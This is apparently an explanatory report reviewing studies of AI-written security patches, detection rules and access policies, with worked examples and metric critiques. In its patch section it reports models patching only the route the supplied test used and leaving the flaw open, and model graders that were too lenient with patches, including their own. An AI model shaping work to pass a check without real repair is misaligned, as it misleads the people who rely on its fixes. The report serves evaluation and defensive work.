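The researchers sorted the patches into five outcomes. The first two shares in this table come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary updated after the team revised the paper in October. The approximate shares are calculated from totals that 山下's *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (2026) reports from the revised paper.

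| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else (a clean fix) | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open | about 49% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new vulnerability | about 2% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new vulnerability | about 2% |

The last three rows add up to the 53.9% that 1Password reported as unfixed, newly vulnerable or both. Nearly all of these patches left the old flaw open. The models often closed only the route that the supplied test used and missed a neighboring route to the same flaw, or they overlooked related code in another file. Some of the patches that changed other behavior rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones.

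More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, meaning they blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. Spring AI, for example, passed user input to an evaluator, a component that runs short pieces of code written inside text. Both models often neutralized selected characters in the input so that malicious text would not reach the evaluator. This filter may stop the malicious text the models were shown, but different malicious text might still get past it. A correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one.

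The library's website can have the same weakness. Suppose its developers add a length check to the web form and another to the import tool. These checks block every known way to reach the flaw, but the copying routine still accepts any length it receives, so the next tool that calls it without its own check will expose the flaw again.

1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, the web page of the team behind the study, gives the share of robust fixes as 17%, about a third lower than the 26% success rate. A correct patch has to remove the root cause, so 17% is closer to the rate of correct patches than 26% is.

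### Did the prompts and settings hold the models back?

In September, Trail of Bits published a response called *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. According to Wheeler's summary, the study's researchers told the agents to apply the wrong fix in some prompts, prohibited testing in some, and used only the default reasoning settings, not the highest available. If so, the average success rate understates what a careful user would get.

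The wrong guidance did lower the average. When the prompt contained only vetted, correct guidance, 31% of patches were clean fixes, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the fix. According to 山下, the rate was 24.7% with no guidance on how to fix the flaw and 7.4% with a plausible but wrong fix. Some models followed the wrong instruction even after their own tools returned evidence against it.

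But wrong guidance explains only a small part of the low score. Even with vetted guidance, more than two thirds of the patches were not clean fixes. And wrong guidance is a realistic condition to test, because a vulnerability report can misidentify the cause.

The effect of the ban on testing is harder to estimate. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, notes that Le and colleagues saw a 20-point gain on C and C++ bugs when the prompt explained how to build and test the code. That gain was in stopping the PoC, which is easier than a clean fix, so the ban may have reduced the clean-fix rate of 1Password's models by less than 20 points.

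The default reasoning effort was medium for ChatGPT 5.5 and high for Opus 4.8. More effort might have helped, but perhaps only modestly, since a fivefold increase in the spending limit barely raised Codex's success rate on PatchBench. A spending limit differs from a reasoning setting, though, so a rerun at maximum effort would be better evidence.

1Password replied that this first phase modeled the constraints a developer might work under, including default settings, cost limits and incorrect information. It acknowledged feedback that these constraints may have limited what the tools could produce. The 26% therefore measures how models performed with default settings and a mixture of good and bad advice, not the upper limit of what they can do.

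### Can the models' own grades be trusted?

The models under test also graded the patches. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session with a separate prompt, and then the other model graded it. Mierczuk and colleagues gave the two grades equal weight because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own patches. People reviewed cases where the models disagreed. The maintainers' fix was the reference for a correct patch.

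The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer objects to this arrangement in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*. If both models have the same blind spot, the grader will miss what the patch writer missed. Ottenheimer also notes that, in the original paper, the automated grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. That is a poor result, but the graders may have been wrong less often about whether the flaw was fixed. There were five possible outcomes, so some mismatches may concern only whether a patch changed other behavior.

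The Copy Fail patches are stronger evidence. The kernel maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, a count that is wrong by one, and their next change corrected it. The graders' answer key included the faulty fix but not the correction. Of the 783 Copy Fail patches, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught it in 24 of those. The researchers identified the 248 by comparing each patch with the corrected fix, so this count doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

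Counting the 224 missed cases would raise the share of patches that add a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%. If the graders had passed all of these cases as clean fixes, the true clean rate would be about 22%, not 26%. Chrome had a similar problem. Around 40% of patches that used the right overall design moved the flaw to another function instead of removing it, and the graders accepted many of these as clean.

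Both of these known errors made the models look better than they were, so the objection to the grading is a reason to suspect that the true clean rate under the study's conditions was below 26%. The objections to the prompts and settings are about how well the models would do under better conditions, so a critic can hold both views. The revised paper still reports 26.0% and 4.5%.

Other criticism concerns the paper's scholarship. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that the paper cites only 19 sources, states that very little prior work exists, and omits obvious predecessors such as Meta's AutoPatchBench. The paper's "peer review" was a reading by three people from the industry. 1Password has also changed how it describes its starting hypothesis, from a prediction in the original paper that more than 30% of patches would fail or add a vulnerability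 to an expected success rate above 67% in the updated summary. These are good reasons to be wary of the paper's broader conclusions, but they don't show that any patch received the wrong grade. 1Password has released all 6,480 patches, so other researchers can regrade them.

### How would people have done?

The study has no comparison group of human programmers, so it's unclear whether a 26% success rate is low by human standards. flyingpenguin argues that people's fixes are often defective too and gives two examples from the paper. One is the kernel maintainers' off-by-one error. In the other, the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with their own, and their version let a client crash the program.

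Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the paper discusses them because something went wrong. They do show that a maintainer's fix is an unreliable standard for correctness. The study treated that fix as correct, so it could not measure how often people fail.

1Password's updated summary doesn't answer this objection. In a passage of the paper that Wheeler quotes, the researchers argue that a reviewer must understand the code at least as well as someone who could write a good patch from scratch to judge a complex patch with confidence. If so, a model that is usually wrong saves little time on complex flaws. The argument is plausible, but the researchers didn't time anyone reviewing or writing patches.

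Each patch attempt, including validation, cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a clean rate of 26%, each clean fix cost roughly $10. Paying an expert to identify the one clean patch among four costs more.

### How far do six complex flaws generalize?

The researchers deliberately chose complex flaws and described this limit in the paper, but Wheeler notes that news summaries often left it out. For example, eSecurity Planet's headline, *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, doesn't mention it. 1Password contributed to the confusion, because the paper's original title refers to frontier models' patches in general and the team's web page gives its percentages for "AI-generated patches". The October revision, which Hoodlet did not work on, narrowed the title to patches that language models write for complex, novel vulnerabilities.

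The new title is more accurate, but the small number of flaws is still a problem. With about a thousand patches per flaw, the study gives a good idea of how these two models handle these six flaws, but a much weaker one of how they would handle a seventh, because the clean rate varied widely from flaw to flaw. Each flaw makes up about a sixth of the average, so replacing one that the models never fixed with one that they fixed 60% of the time would have raised the overall rate by about 10 points.

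The study does not cover bugs that need only a one-line bounds check, the kind of local repair that Wheeler's guide lists among AI's strengths.

### What the 86% adds

Trail of Bits excluded attempts that seemed to have used the maintainers' fix and found that 2,634 of the remaining 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the supplied exploit. It warned that this figure is far too high as a measure of repair.

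The gap between 86% and 26% is not surprising, since PatchBench also showed a wide gap between stopping the PoC and fixing the vulnerability. However, the difference between the two figures isn't the share of patches that only looked like fixes, because Trail of Bits counted about half as many patches as 1Password, and the two sets of patches may differ in their mix of flaws and prompts.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and the 1Password paper includes a critical case study of two patches from that program. 1Password used the paper to launch its research team. According to Hussain, who once worked at Trail of Bits, its three authors all came to 1Password from Trail of Bits. These ties are a reason to check the claims against the released patches, but they don't make either percentage wrong.

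### Which number to use

The choice of figure depends on what a defender has to decide:

| Figure | What it measures | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | Patches that blocked the supplied exploit | Whether to use a patch as a stopgap against that exploit |
| 46% | Patches that fixed the flaw without adding another, including those that changed other behavior | Whether to accept some disruption in an emergency |
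| 31% and 15% | Clean fixes with vetted guidance and with wrong guidance | Whether to verify a vulnerability report before giving it to a model |
| 26% | Clean fixes across all the prompts | Whether to deploy patches for complex flaws without expert review |
| 17% | Clean fixes that were also robust | How many patches will need no further work |

The case for expert review would be just as strong if the success rate were 22% or 31% instead of 26%. Anthropic, whose model was one of the two tested, recommended in feedback to 1Password that experts in the relevant software remain the final reviewers, and that patches be verified by running the code instead of only reading it.

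None of these figures predicts how well a newer model will do on a particular team's code. A team can check this by running 1Password's released test software on vulnerabilities the team has already fixed and comparing the model's patches with its own. When a vendor claims a success rate, Pogorelec suggests asking whether the score includes the maintainers' tests, whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history, what instructions the prompt included about building and testing, and how the vendor counted timeouts and pipeline errors.

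## How good are AI-written detection rules?

In the most realistic published comparison, AI-written detection rules were about as precise as human-written ones but raised less than a quarter as many correct alerts. The comparison covers only email, and the company that ran it was testing its own product. Other researchers have run AI-written rules against staged attacks, or asked a language model to read the rules and grade them. There is less evidence for detection rules than for patches, and much of it shows only whether a rule looks right, without testing whether it works.

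### From threat report to working rule

Many rules start from a threat report, in which analysts describe what intruders did in a real attack. *From Texts to Rules*, a paper by Cai, Qiu and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, gives the example of intruders who used PowerShell to uninstall part of Windows Defender. PowerShell is a Windows tool for typed commands, and Windows Defender is the built-in antivirus program.

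The rule's author first picks a log source, because a rule can only match what the organization records. Windows can log each program that starts, together with the command that started it. The author then turns the reported behavior into a query, which in plain words looks like this:

```
log source:        programs started on Windows
program:           PowerShell
command contains:  the uninstall command (either of its two names)
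command contains:  Windows-Defender
alert when:        all of these match
```

In the last step, tuning, the author runs the query on past logs and checks what it matches. If the organization's own technicians uninstall Defender when they set up certain servers, the author adds an exception for that job.

This example uses Sigma, a format for rules about logs. Software converts a Sigma rule into a query for the organization's security information and event management system (SIEM), which gathers logs from many machines and runs rules over them. YARA rules match patterns in files, mainly to recognize malware. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) illustrates the format with a joke rule that flags any file containing phrases such as "Just one more coffee". Snort and Suricata, two traffic-inspection programs, use similar rules to match network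 traffic.

Threat reports are more useful for writing Sigma rules than YARA or Snort rules. More than 94% of the reports that Cai and colleagues collected contain complete commands, which a Sigma rule can match. Of the 1,239 public YARA rules they examined, only two had an accompanying report with all the details the rule needed. Snort rules rely heavily on network addresses, which soon go out of date.

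### Why a low false positive rate can still be too high

Suppose an organization logs 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. One of its rules has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate (the share of harmless events that raise an alert) of 0.1%.

```
real alerts  = 10 × 0.90       = 9
false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
precision    = 9 ÷ 1,009       ≈ 0.9%
```

The rule correctly ignores 99.9% of harmless events, yet more than 99% of its alerts are false. An analyst spending five minutes on each alert would need about ten working days to review one day's alerts. Perfect recall would add only one real alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one false alert for every 111,000 harmless events.

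A test therefore needs a great many harmless events, and a single score that mixes the two rates can mislead. *GenTI* (2026), a benchmark for Snort, Suricata and YARA rules, usefully measures effectiveness by replaying labeled traffic through the rules, but it gives the detection rate and the false positive rate equal weight. In the example above, raising recall by one percentage point catches an average of 0.1 more attacks per day, while raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 10,000 false alerts.

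Shukla, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) describe in *RuleGenie* how overlapping rules tire analysts with repeated alerts, which may lead them to overlook a real threat. A model that makes rules easier to write could make this worse, even if each rule is reasonable on its own.

### Sublime Security's test of its own product

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) compared email detection rules written by humans with rules written by an AI agent called ADÉ (Automated Detection Engineer). All seven researchers work for Sublime Security, the company that built ADÉ. Sublime's experts also wrote the human rules, and the test emails came from the company's collection.

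The researchers removed one human-written rule at a time from ADÉ's knowledge base, gave ADÉ one malicious email that the missing rule would have caught, and asked it to write a new rule. ADÉ could consult the remaining rules, check the syntax of its drafts and test them on past email. The researchers then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails that people had submitted to Sublime over 14 days, and compared the alerts with experts' labels for those emails.

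Their accuracy score averages two shares:

```
score = ½ × (real alerts ÷ all alerts + unique real alerts ÷ all alerts)
```

A real alert is unique if none of Sublime's other published rules caught the same email. A rule therefore scores higher for catching emails the other rules miss, as well as for being precise.

| Target of the rule | Human: real / false alerts | ADÉ: real / false alerts | Human score | ADÉ score |
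|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callback scam in a PDF | 756 / 9 | 31 / 0 | 0.982 | 0.871 |
| Script inside an attached email | 276 / 0 | 239 / 0 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Malicious web page as attachment | 14 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 0.813 | 0.625 |
| Business fraud with mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 1 | 35 / 0 | 0.754 | 0.557 |
| Coinbase impersonation | 33 / 2 | 116 / 16 | 0.914 | 0.723 |
| Fake voicemail notice | 304 / 40 | 6 / 0 | 0.826 | 0.917 |
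| Phishing through a Microsoft form | 57 / 0 | 56 / 0 | 0.711 | 0.714 |
| Piano giveaway scam | 99 / 1 | 38 / 0 | 0.780 | 0.737 |
| Fake photo-sharing spam | 231 / 9 | 202 / 0 | 0.913 | 0.963 |
| Explicit group invitation | 10 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Lookalike domain | 8 / 2 | 6 / 0 | 0.800 | 1.000 |

Overall, 98% of the alerts from both ADÉ's rules and the human-written rules were real, but ADÉ's rules raised only 740 real alerts, compared with 3,345 for the human-written rules. Most of the shortfall comes from two rules, one for callback scams and one for mismatched reply addresses. On the Microsoft form, ADÉ's rule caught one fewer email than the human-written rule.

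The accuracy score doesn't reflect much of this difference. ADÉ scored higher than the human rules in five cases, lower in five and the same in one. Its voicemail rule scored 0.917 and the human rule 0.826, even though ADÉ's rule caught 6 emails and the human rule caught 304. The formula leaves out missed attacks because Bertiger and colleagues thought it too hard to know what a rule should have caught. A defender who chose rules by this score could end up with very few false alarms but a lot of undetected phishing.

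Bertiger and colleagues say ADÉ's rules were narrow because of the task. ADÉ worked from a single email, while the people writing rules had drawn on a large collection to cover a whole type of attack. They reasonably call the comparison "somewhat apples to oranges", and a model with more examples might write broader rules. But the Coinbase results suggest that broader rules also raise more false alerts. ADÉ's Coinbase rule was its only one to catch more attacks than the human version, and it produced all 16 of ADÉ's false alerts.

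The second metric is the expected cost of a valid rule, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. A rule with a syntax error can't run, so the agent must try again. If a $1 attempt works half the time, a valid rule costs $2. ADÉ needed one to three attempts and spent $1.51 to $5.13 per rule, or $2.55 on average. That is cheap compared with an expert's time, but it excludes the time a person spends reviewing the rule.

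The researchers measured robustness with a formula that grades a rule's text and gives it a brittleness score from 0 to 100, where lower is better. Matches on general signs, such as a sender's reputation, lower the score. Exact matches on one address or file raise it, because they may fit only the case at hand. ADÉ's rules averaged 69.1 and the human rules 68.8, which is nearly the same. The researchers left it to future work to attack the rules and test whether the score predicts how well they hold up.

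The 98% precision probably would not hold in an ordinary mailbox. The human rules caught 2,428 emails that no other rule caught, so more than 5% of the 45,000 test emails were malicious. People had submitted these emails for analysis, and everyday mail contains a smaller share of attacks. At its false positive rate in the test, ADÉ's Coinbase rule would raise nearly 400 false alerts per million harmless emails. The other ten AI rules raised none, but the test was too small to rule out a false positive rate that would be a nuisance at a large company.

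The company's stake in the result is another reason for caution. The paper lists at least 18 rules as tested but gives results for 11. But the researchers also published figures showing that their product caught far fewer attacks than their own experts' rules, and a company intent on advertising would have been tempted to leave those figures out.

### Rules tested on staged attacks

Cai and colleagues tested AI-written log detection rules by carrying out the attacks the rules were meant to detect. Their system, SIGMERGE, runs on a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. It extracts the attacker's technique and command from a threat report, adds background from public catalogs of weaknesses and defenses, and writes a Sigma rule using similar existing rules.

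To test SIGMERGE's rules, the researchers tried to reproduce the attacks from ten real reports on a Windows machine and sent the logs to a SIEM. All ten rules were valid, and eight detected the attack. One rule failed because its conditions were too strict. The researchers could not reproduce the remaining attack, so a fairer count is eight out of nine. Each rule took 12 to 20 seconds to generate.

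A larger test used 200 malicious commands, all variants of the reported attacks, and 600 harmless commands chosen to resemble them. The rules missed 12.0% of the malicious commands and raised false alerts on 7.17% of the harmless ones. Applied to all million events in the base-rate example, that false positive rate would mean more than 70,000 false alerts a day, but most everyday events look nothing like an attack. If 1,000 of those events resembled an attack as closely as the harmless test commands did, the rules would raise about 72 false alerts on them. Nobody has measured how common such look-alikes are, so the result doesn't show how many false alerts an analyst would have to handle.

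SIGMERGE's most impressive result comes from a weaker kind of test, which measures how similar its rules are to human-written ones. On 153 commands that already had a human-written Sigma rule, SIGMERGE scored 74.7 out of 100, while the best general-purpose model scored 42.2, even with examples to copy from. The score is based on the fields, values and logical conditions that two rules share. Two rules can differ in all of these and still detect the same attack, so the gap may exaggerate how much better SIGMERGE is at detection. The official Sigma repository has also accepted four of SIGMERGE's rules, but acceptance is only weak evidence of quality, as it is for a merged patch.

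*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the work involved in writing detection rules. Four Microsoft researchers carried out attacks based on 37 public reports in an isolated part of the company's cloud, and recorded the logs along with harmless background activity. An agent had to find the relevant report, work out which logs to search, try out queries, and submit a Sigma rule and a working query. The test had 50 tasks and covered 16 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

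Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.637 out of 1, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.624. The best OpenAI configuration, GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort, scored 0.572, and the weakest, o4-mini, scored 0.360. Newer models have since been released.

A score of 0.637 does not mean that the rules caught 64% of attacks. Up to 0.35 of each score rewards intermediate steps, such as choosing the right report or running at least two working queries. The remaining 0.65 is for the final result, and of that Opus 4.6 earned 0.372, or 57% of what was available. Part of the final result is an F1 score for the query, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

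```
F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)
```

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The researchers wrote patterns that identify each attack in the logs, and a program checked the query's results against them. A language model, GPT-5-Mini, read the Sigma rule and graded its syntax and how specifically it targeted the attack. Security researchers reviewed a sample of its grades and agreed with them.

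Results varied widely with the task. The average score across all models was 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines, 0.517 for Kubernetes (a system that manages software across many machines), and 0.282 for other cloud services. All eight cloud tasks involved several steps spread over different logs, while many of the Linux tasks involved a single step, so the gap may be due more to complexity than to the cloud. In repeated runs on 25 of the tasks, Opus 4.6 scored anywhere from 0 to 0.943, so a team can't tell from the average alone which rules are bad.

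Access to threat reports helped less than Chakraborty and colleagues suggest. When they took the reports away from five models, total scores fell by 0.077 to 0.150, and they concluded that the reports are essential for good rules. But part of that drop was automatic, because a model without reports loses the points for finding the right one. The quality of the final rule and query fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models could still explore the logs and look up attack techniques, which seems to have been enough for much of the work.

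Published tests of network rules also differ in how much they prove. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) describes a system that writes Suricata rules from recorded malware traffic. The recordings trigger 480 rules in ET Open, a public rule set, and 214 of those are newer than the model's training data, so the model can't have memorized them. The generated rules raised alerts on 0.0072% of harmless connections. That is far below the 0.1% in the base-rate example, but it would still mean about 72 false alerts per million harmless connections.

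However, the test counts a connection as relevant only if an ET Open rule raises an alert on it, so these human-written rules have perfect precision by definition. If an AI-written rule catches an attack that they miss, the test counts that alert as false.

A detection rate can also overstate how well rules work. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) measured detection on the same attack recordings it used to generate the rules. The paper argues that a rule's purpose is to catch the given attack, and that other studies test rules the same way. Such a test shows that a rule catches the attack it was generated from, but not that it would catch the next attack of that type. Even so, the system failed to produce a rule for 18.5% of the attacks.

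### Valid syntax says little about detection

In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) found that a well-formed rule can still be poor at detecting attacks. They trained two small models on public Sigma rules and compared them with six general-purpose models on 188 tasks. None of the test rules appeared in the training data, although rules very similar to some of them may have.

One task was to detect when someone uses the download program curl to read a file on the same machine. The human-written rule checked for the program's name and for the text `file:///` in the command. Sigma-Hunter's rule checked for both too. The rule by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss:20b checked only for the text, so it would also raise alerts for unrelated programs that use `file:///` addresses. Sigma-Hunter's and gpt-oss:20b's rules both scored 10 out of 10 for syntax and for their choice of log fields,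 but for overall quality Sigma-Hunter's scored 10 and gpt-oss:20b's scored 5.

The averages show the same pattern:

| Model | Syntax | Detection logic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-Hunter (Mistral) | 9.29 | 8.04 | 8.17 |
| Sigma-Hunter (Phi-4) | 8.17 | 8.01 | 8.03 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 9.08 | 7.83 | 7.88 |
| Llama 4 | 9.09 | 6.98 | 7.36 |
| Phi-4 without the training | 7.89 | 6.20 | 6.82 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 7.64 | 3.83 | 5.28 |
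| Mistral without the training | 3.84 | 3.56 | 4.61 |

Valid syntax is a poor guide to how well a rule will detect attacks. Llama 4 wrote valid rules more reliably than the Phi-4 version of Sigma-Hunter but scored a full point lower on detection logic. Gemma 3 did nearly as well as untrained Phi-4 on syntax but far worse on logic. Syntax is still worth checking, because an invalid rule detects nothing.

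One of the tested models, gpt-oss:20b, also assigned all the scores except those for syntax and log fields. If it overrated its own rules, they may deserve less than 7.88, but that would make Sigma-Hunter's lead larger, so the bias wouldn't undermine the main result. A more serious limit is that Davaslioglu and Kompella did not run the rules on logs, and no human expert checked the grades. Each prompt also contained field names, sample values and the logical condition from the human rule, so a model that starts from a bare threat report would probably do worse.

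The central finding doesn't depend on this judge, because results from rules run on real systems also support it. All ten of SIGMERGE's rules were valid, including the one that was too strict to detect its attack. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues tested public YARA rules. These rules scored almost perfectly on automated quality checks, but many raised false alerts or detected nothing.

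The difficulty of writing valid syntax depends on the rule format. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), a study of Snort rules, no model with fewer than 4 billion parameters produced a valid rule, and larger models tended to do better. SIGMERGE's model is smaller than that, but training on Sigma rules was enough for it to write valid ones. Training and automatic checks can largely solve syntax problems, so valid syntax is a poor basis for comparing current systems.

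*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSigma, a system that writes detection rules from threat reports. It uses public databases to fill gaps in a report, splits the attack into steps and finds existing Sigma rules for similar steps. One model then adapts those rules, and a judge, which can be the same model, scores the draft and suggests changes for up to five rounds.

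On 20 articles about cloud attacks, all the rules AutoSigma wrote with an OpenAI model were valid, compared with 78% with a small local model and 94% for an earlier system, LLMCloudHunter. AutoSigma's rules fully covered 83% of the human-written reference rules, and LLMCloudHunter's covered 74%. On five reports about the hacking group APT41, removing AutoSigma's judge lowered the share of valid rules from 100% to 87% with the OpenAI model and from 76% to 50% with the local model.

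The AutoSigma study did not measure false alerts. On the APT41 reports, rules from AutoSigma's OpenAI version included 95.6% of the listed indicators, such as addresses and file names, compared with 17.6% for rules from GPT-4o on its own. AutoSigma therefore leaves out less of the report, but an indicator can be out of date by the time the rule is in use, and a rule that includes it may never match anything again. The researchers also measured how closely the rules resembled the report in meaning, and AutoSigma scored 0.764 to GPT-4o's 0.718. A well-written summary of the report could also score well on that measure without being able to detect an attack.

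AutoSigma wrote an average of 21 rules per cloud article, compared with 8 for the earlier system. About 12 of the 21 had no counterpart among the human-written rules. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues count these as new discoveries, but the rules were not tested on logs, so they could equally produce noise. The researchers leave trials on live alerts to future work.

### Human-written rules are flawed too

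Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues collected 8.4 million YARA rules from 1,853 public repositories. Most were copies, and only about 94,400 had distinct logic. The researchers then tested 14,595 rules, each found in at least three repositories, on both malware and harmless programs.

The rules averaged 99.45 out of 100 on a checker that reads a rule without running it. In use, many of them raised too many false alerts or never matched anything. One widely shared rule, which looks for a common way of encoding text, raised 1,337 false alerts and was among the slowest to run. In general, slower rules were no more accurate.

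The public collections are also out of date. Half of the repositories had not changed for more than two years, and rules copied from one repository to another arrived after a median delay of 4.2 years. The first public rule for the WannaCry ransomware appeared on the day the attack became known, but the first for QakBot, a program that criminals use to break into networks, took more than 12 years. A model that can draft a rule within seconds of reading a report could help, even if its drafts need work.

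Log rules have a milder version of the same problem. Shukla and colleagues found 139 redundant rules among 2,347 public Sigma rules and 58 among 1,640 for Splunk, a widely used SIEM. Models can help find these rules. The proprietary model in the study found over 90% of them, though about a third of the rules it flagged were not redundant.

These public collections are a low standard for AI to meet. By contrast, Sublime's experts maintain their rules, and 98% of the alerts from the 11 rules tested were real. A claim that AI rules are "as good as human ones" therefore means little unless readers know which human rules were used for comparison. The YARA study also leaves out private and commercial rules, which may be better, and according to the study, its laboratory tests don't measure absolute performance.

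The flaws in human rules also weaken the studies that use those rules as an answer key. SIGMERGE's larger test used human rules to decide which commands were malicious, and Sigma-Hunter's judge compared each draft with a human rule. If the human rule misses something, a model that makes the same mistake is still marked correct. The 1Password study had the same problem when its answer key contained the kernel maintainers' faulty fix.

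### No tests on AI-written attacks

None of the five main studies tested its rules on attacks that a model was known to have written or carried out:

| Study | What the rules had to detect | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bertiger and colleagues | Malicious emails that people had submitted | Expert labels, plus a formula for robustness |
| Cai and colleagues | Reproduced attacks and variants of them | Whether the rule raised an alert, with human rules as the answer key |
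| Chakraborty and colleagues | Attacks staged from public reports | Patterns in the logs, plus a model judge |
| Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues | No logs, only reports and reference rules | Syntax checks, overlap and text similarity |
| Davaslioglu and Kompella | No logs, only reference rules | Syntax and field checks, plus a model judge |

AI may well have written some of Sublime's 45,000 emails, but the labels record only whether an email was malicious. A simple next step for a company with that kind of data would be to separate the AI-written emails and compare the rules' results on them.

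The lack of such tests may not matter much yet. According to CISA, AI-driven attacks still use familiar techniques, and the NCSC has found the attack frameworks noisy and easy to detect. A rule that catches a technique when a person uses it should usually catch it when a model does. This reasoning is weaker for rules like ADÉ's, which start from a single example and may match little beyond it. It would also fail if attackers' models began to produce new techniques.

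## How good are AI-written security policies?

Leading AI models nearly always write security policies that a machine will accept, but in a September 2026 test, two of them got only about a third of the policies fully right. Their mistakes granted too much access more often than too little. There is less evidence on AI-written policies than on AI-written patches and detection rules. Four of the main studies come from one research group at the Stevens Institute of Technology, and most of their tasks are synthetic.

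### Least privilege

A good policy follows the principle of least privilege: each person or program gets only the access its work requires. The library's backup job, for example, has a single read permission. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, controls access through a system called identity and access management (IAM). An IAM rule specifies who may take which action, on which resource, and under what conditions. An asterisk in a rule stands for any text, so `s3:*` allows every action on stored files, including deletion.

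Policies often grant too much access because someone took a shortcut. If the backup job fails with an access error, the quickest fix is to write `s3:*` and plan to narrow it later. *CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) describes this as a common and risky workaround. Once the job runs, the errors stop, and people can easily forget to narrow the rule. *ALPS* (2026) cites the security firm Check Point's finding that 98% of serverless functions, small programs that a cloud service runs on demand, have more access than they need. Human-written policies, like the public detection rules, are therefore a low standard for judging AI-written ones.

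Tools that find flaws in code are little help in checking security policies. A sanitizer exposes a memory error by crashing the program. But as Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) explain in *AutoCedar*, one user reading another user's record is a flaw only if the organization meant to forbid it, and the code doesn't record that intention.

Checking a policy by reading it is also unreliable. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, gave 41 software engineers and graduate students an AWS policy with several narrow statements and one that gave access to every storage folder in the account. Only 25 of them correctly listed everything the policy allowed. All 41 did so with a tool that calculates and summarizes what the policy allows, although they had already seen the policy once.

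### A valid policy that allows too much

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. A Cedar policy is a set of permit and forbid rules, and it allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, show how a plain-language request can go wrong in Cedar. A company wants its finance managers to issue payments only during business hours. The invoice must be approved, unless the manager is on the company's network. A natural translation, in simplified form, is:

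```
permit payment when:  finance manager AND business hours AND invoice approved
permit payment when:  finance manager AND company network
```

This policy is valid Cedar, and each rule looks reasonable. However, the network rule leaves out business hours, so it lifts a restriction that the company wanted to keep. For a finance manager, there are eight possible cases:

| Business hours | Company network | Invoice approved | Company's intention | Policy's decision |
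|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | Yes | No | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | No | No | Deny | Deny |
| No | Yes | Yes | Deny | **Allow** |
| No | Yes | No | Deny | **Allow** |
| No | No | Yes | Deny | Deny |
| No | No | No | Deny | Deny |

The policy fails only at night on the company's network, where it lets a manager pay an invoice that nobody has approved. A tester who tries it during the working day, or at night from a home computer, will find no mistakes. One correct repair is a rule that forbids all payments outside business hours.

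### Comparing two policies over every possible request

A person can check eight cases by hand. Real policies also depend on names, amounts and file paths, so the number of possible requests can be unlimited. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, can still compare two policies without trying the requests one by one. It needs the intention in the same formal language as the policy. It then turns both into formulas and runs two searches:

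```
too permissive:  find a request that the policy allows and the intention denies
too strict:      find a request that the intention allows and the policy denies
```

For the payment policy, the search for excessive access finds a counterexample, such as a finance manager on the company's network at night. The search for missing access finds nothing, so the policy is too permissive but never too strict. If both searches find nothing, the two policies are equivalent.

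A solver can prove that a policy matches the intention on every possible request. This is stronger assurance than any number of tests can give, because tests cover only the requests someone tried. Cedar's designers made such proofs possible by keeping the language simple enough for a solver to analyze.

An organization often can't specify the right answer to every request, so researchers use limits instead. A ceiling is the most access a policy may grant, and a floor is the least it must grant. The policy may allow or deny requests that fall between the two.

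A proof covers only the policy. In the payment example, Cedar relies on another program to determine whether it is business hours. If that program's clock is wrong, even a perfect policy will produce the wrong decision.

### How often models write the right policy

Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 requirements from fields such as finance, each with a list of the users, actions and data that the policy could refer to. Each model wrote one Cedar policy per requirement. A solver then ran an average of about eight checks per task, and a policy counted as correct only if it passed them all. The researchers also trained two small open Qwen models on about 5,400 similar tasks.

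| Model | Valid policies | Fully correct policies | Failed checks for excessive access | Failed checks for missing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
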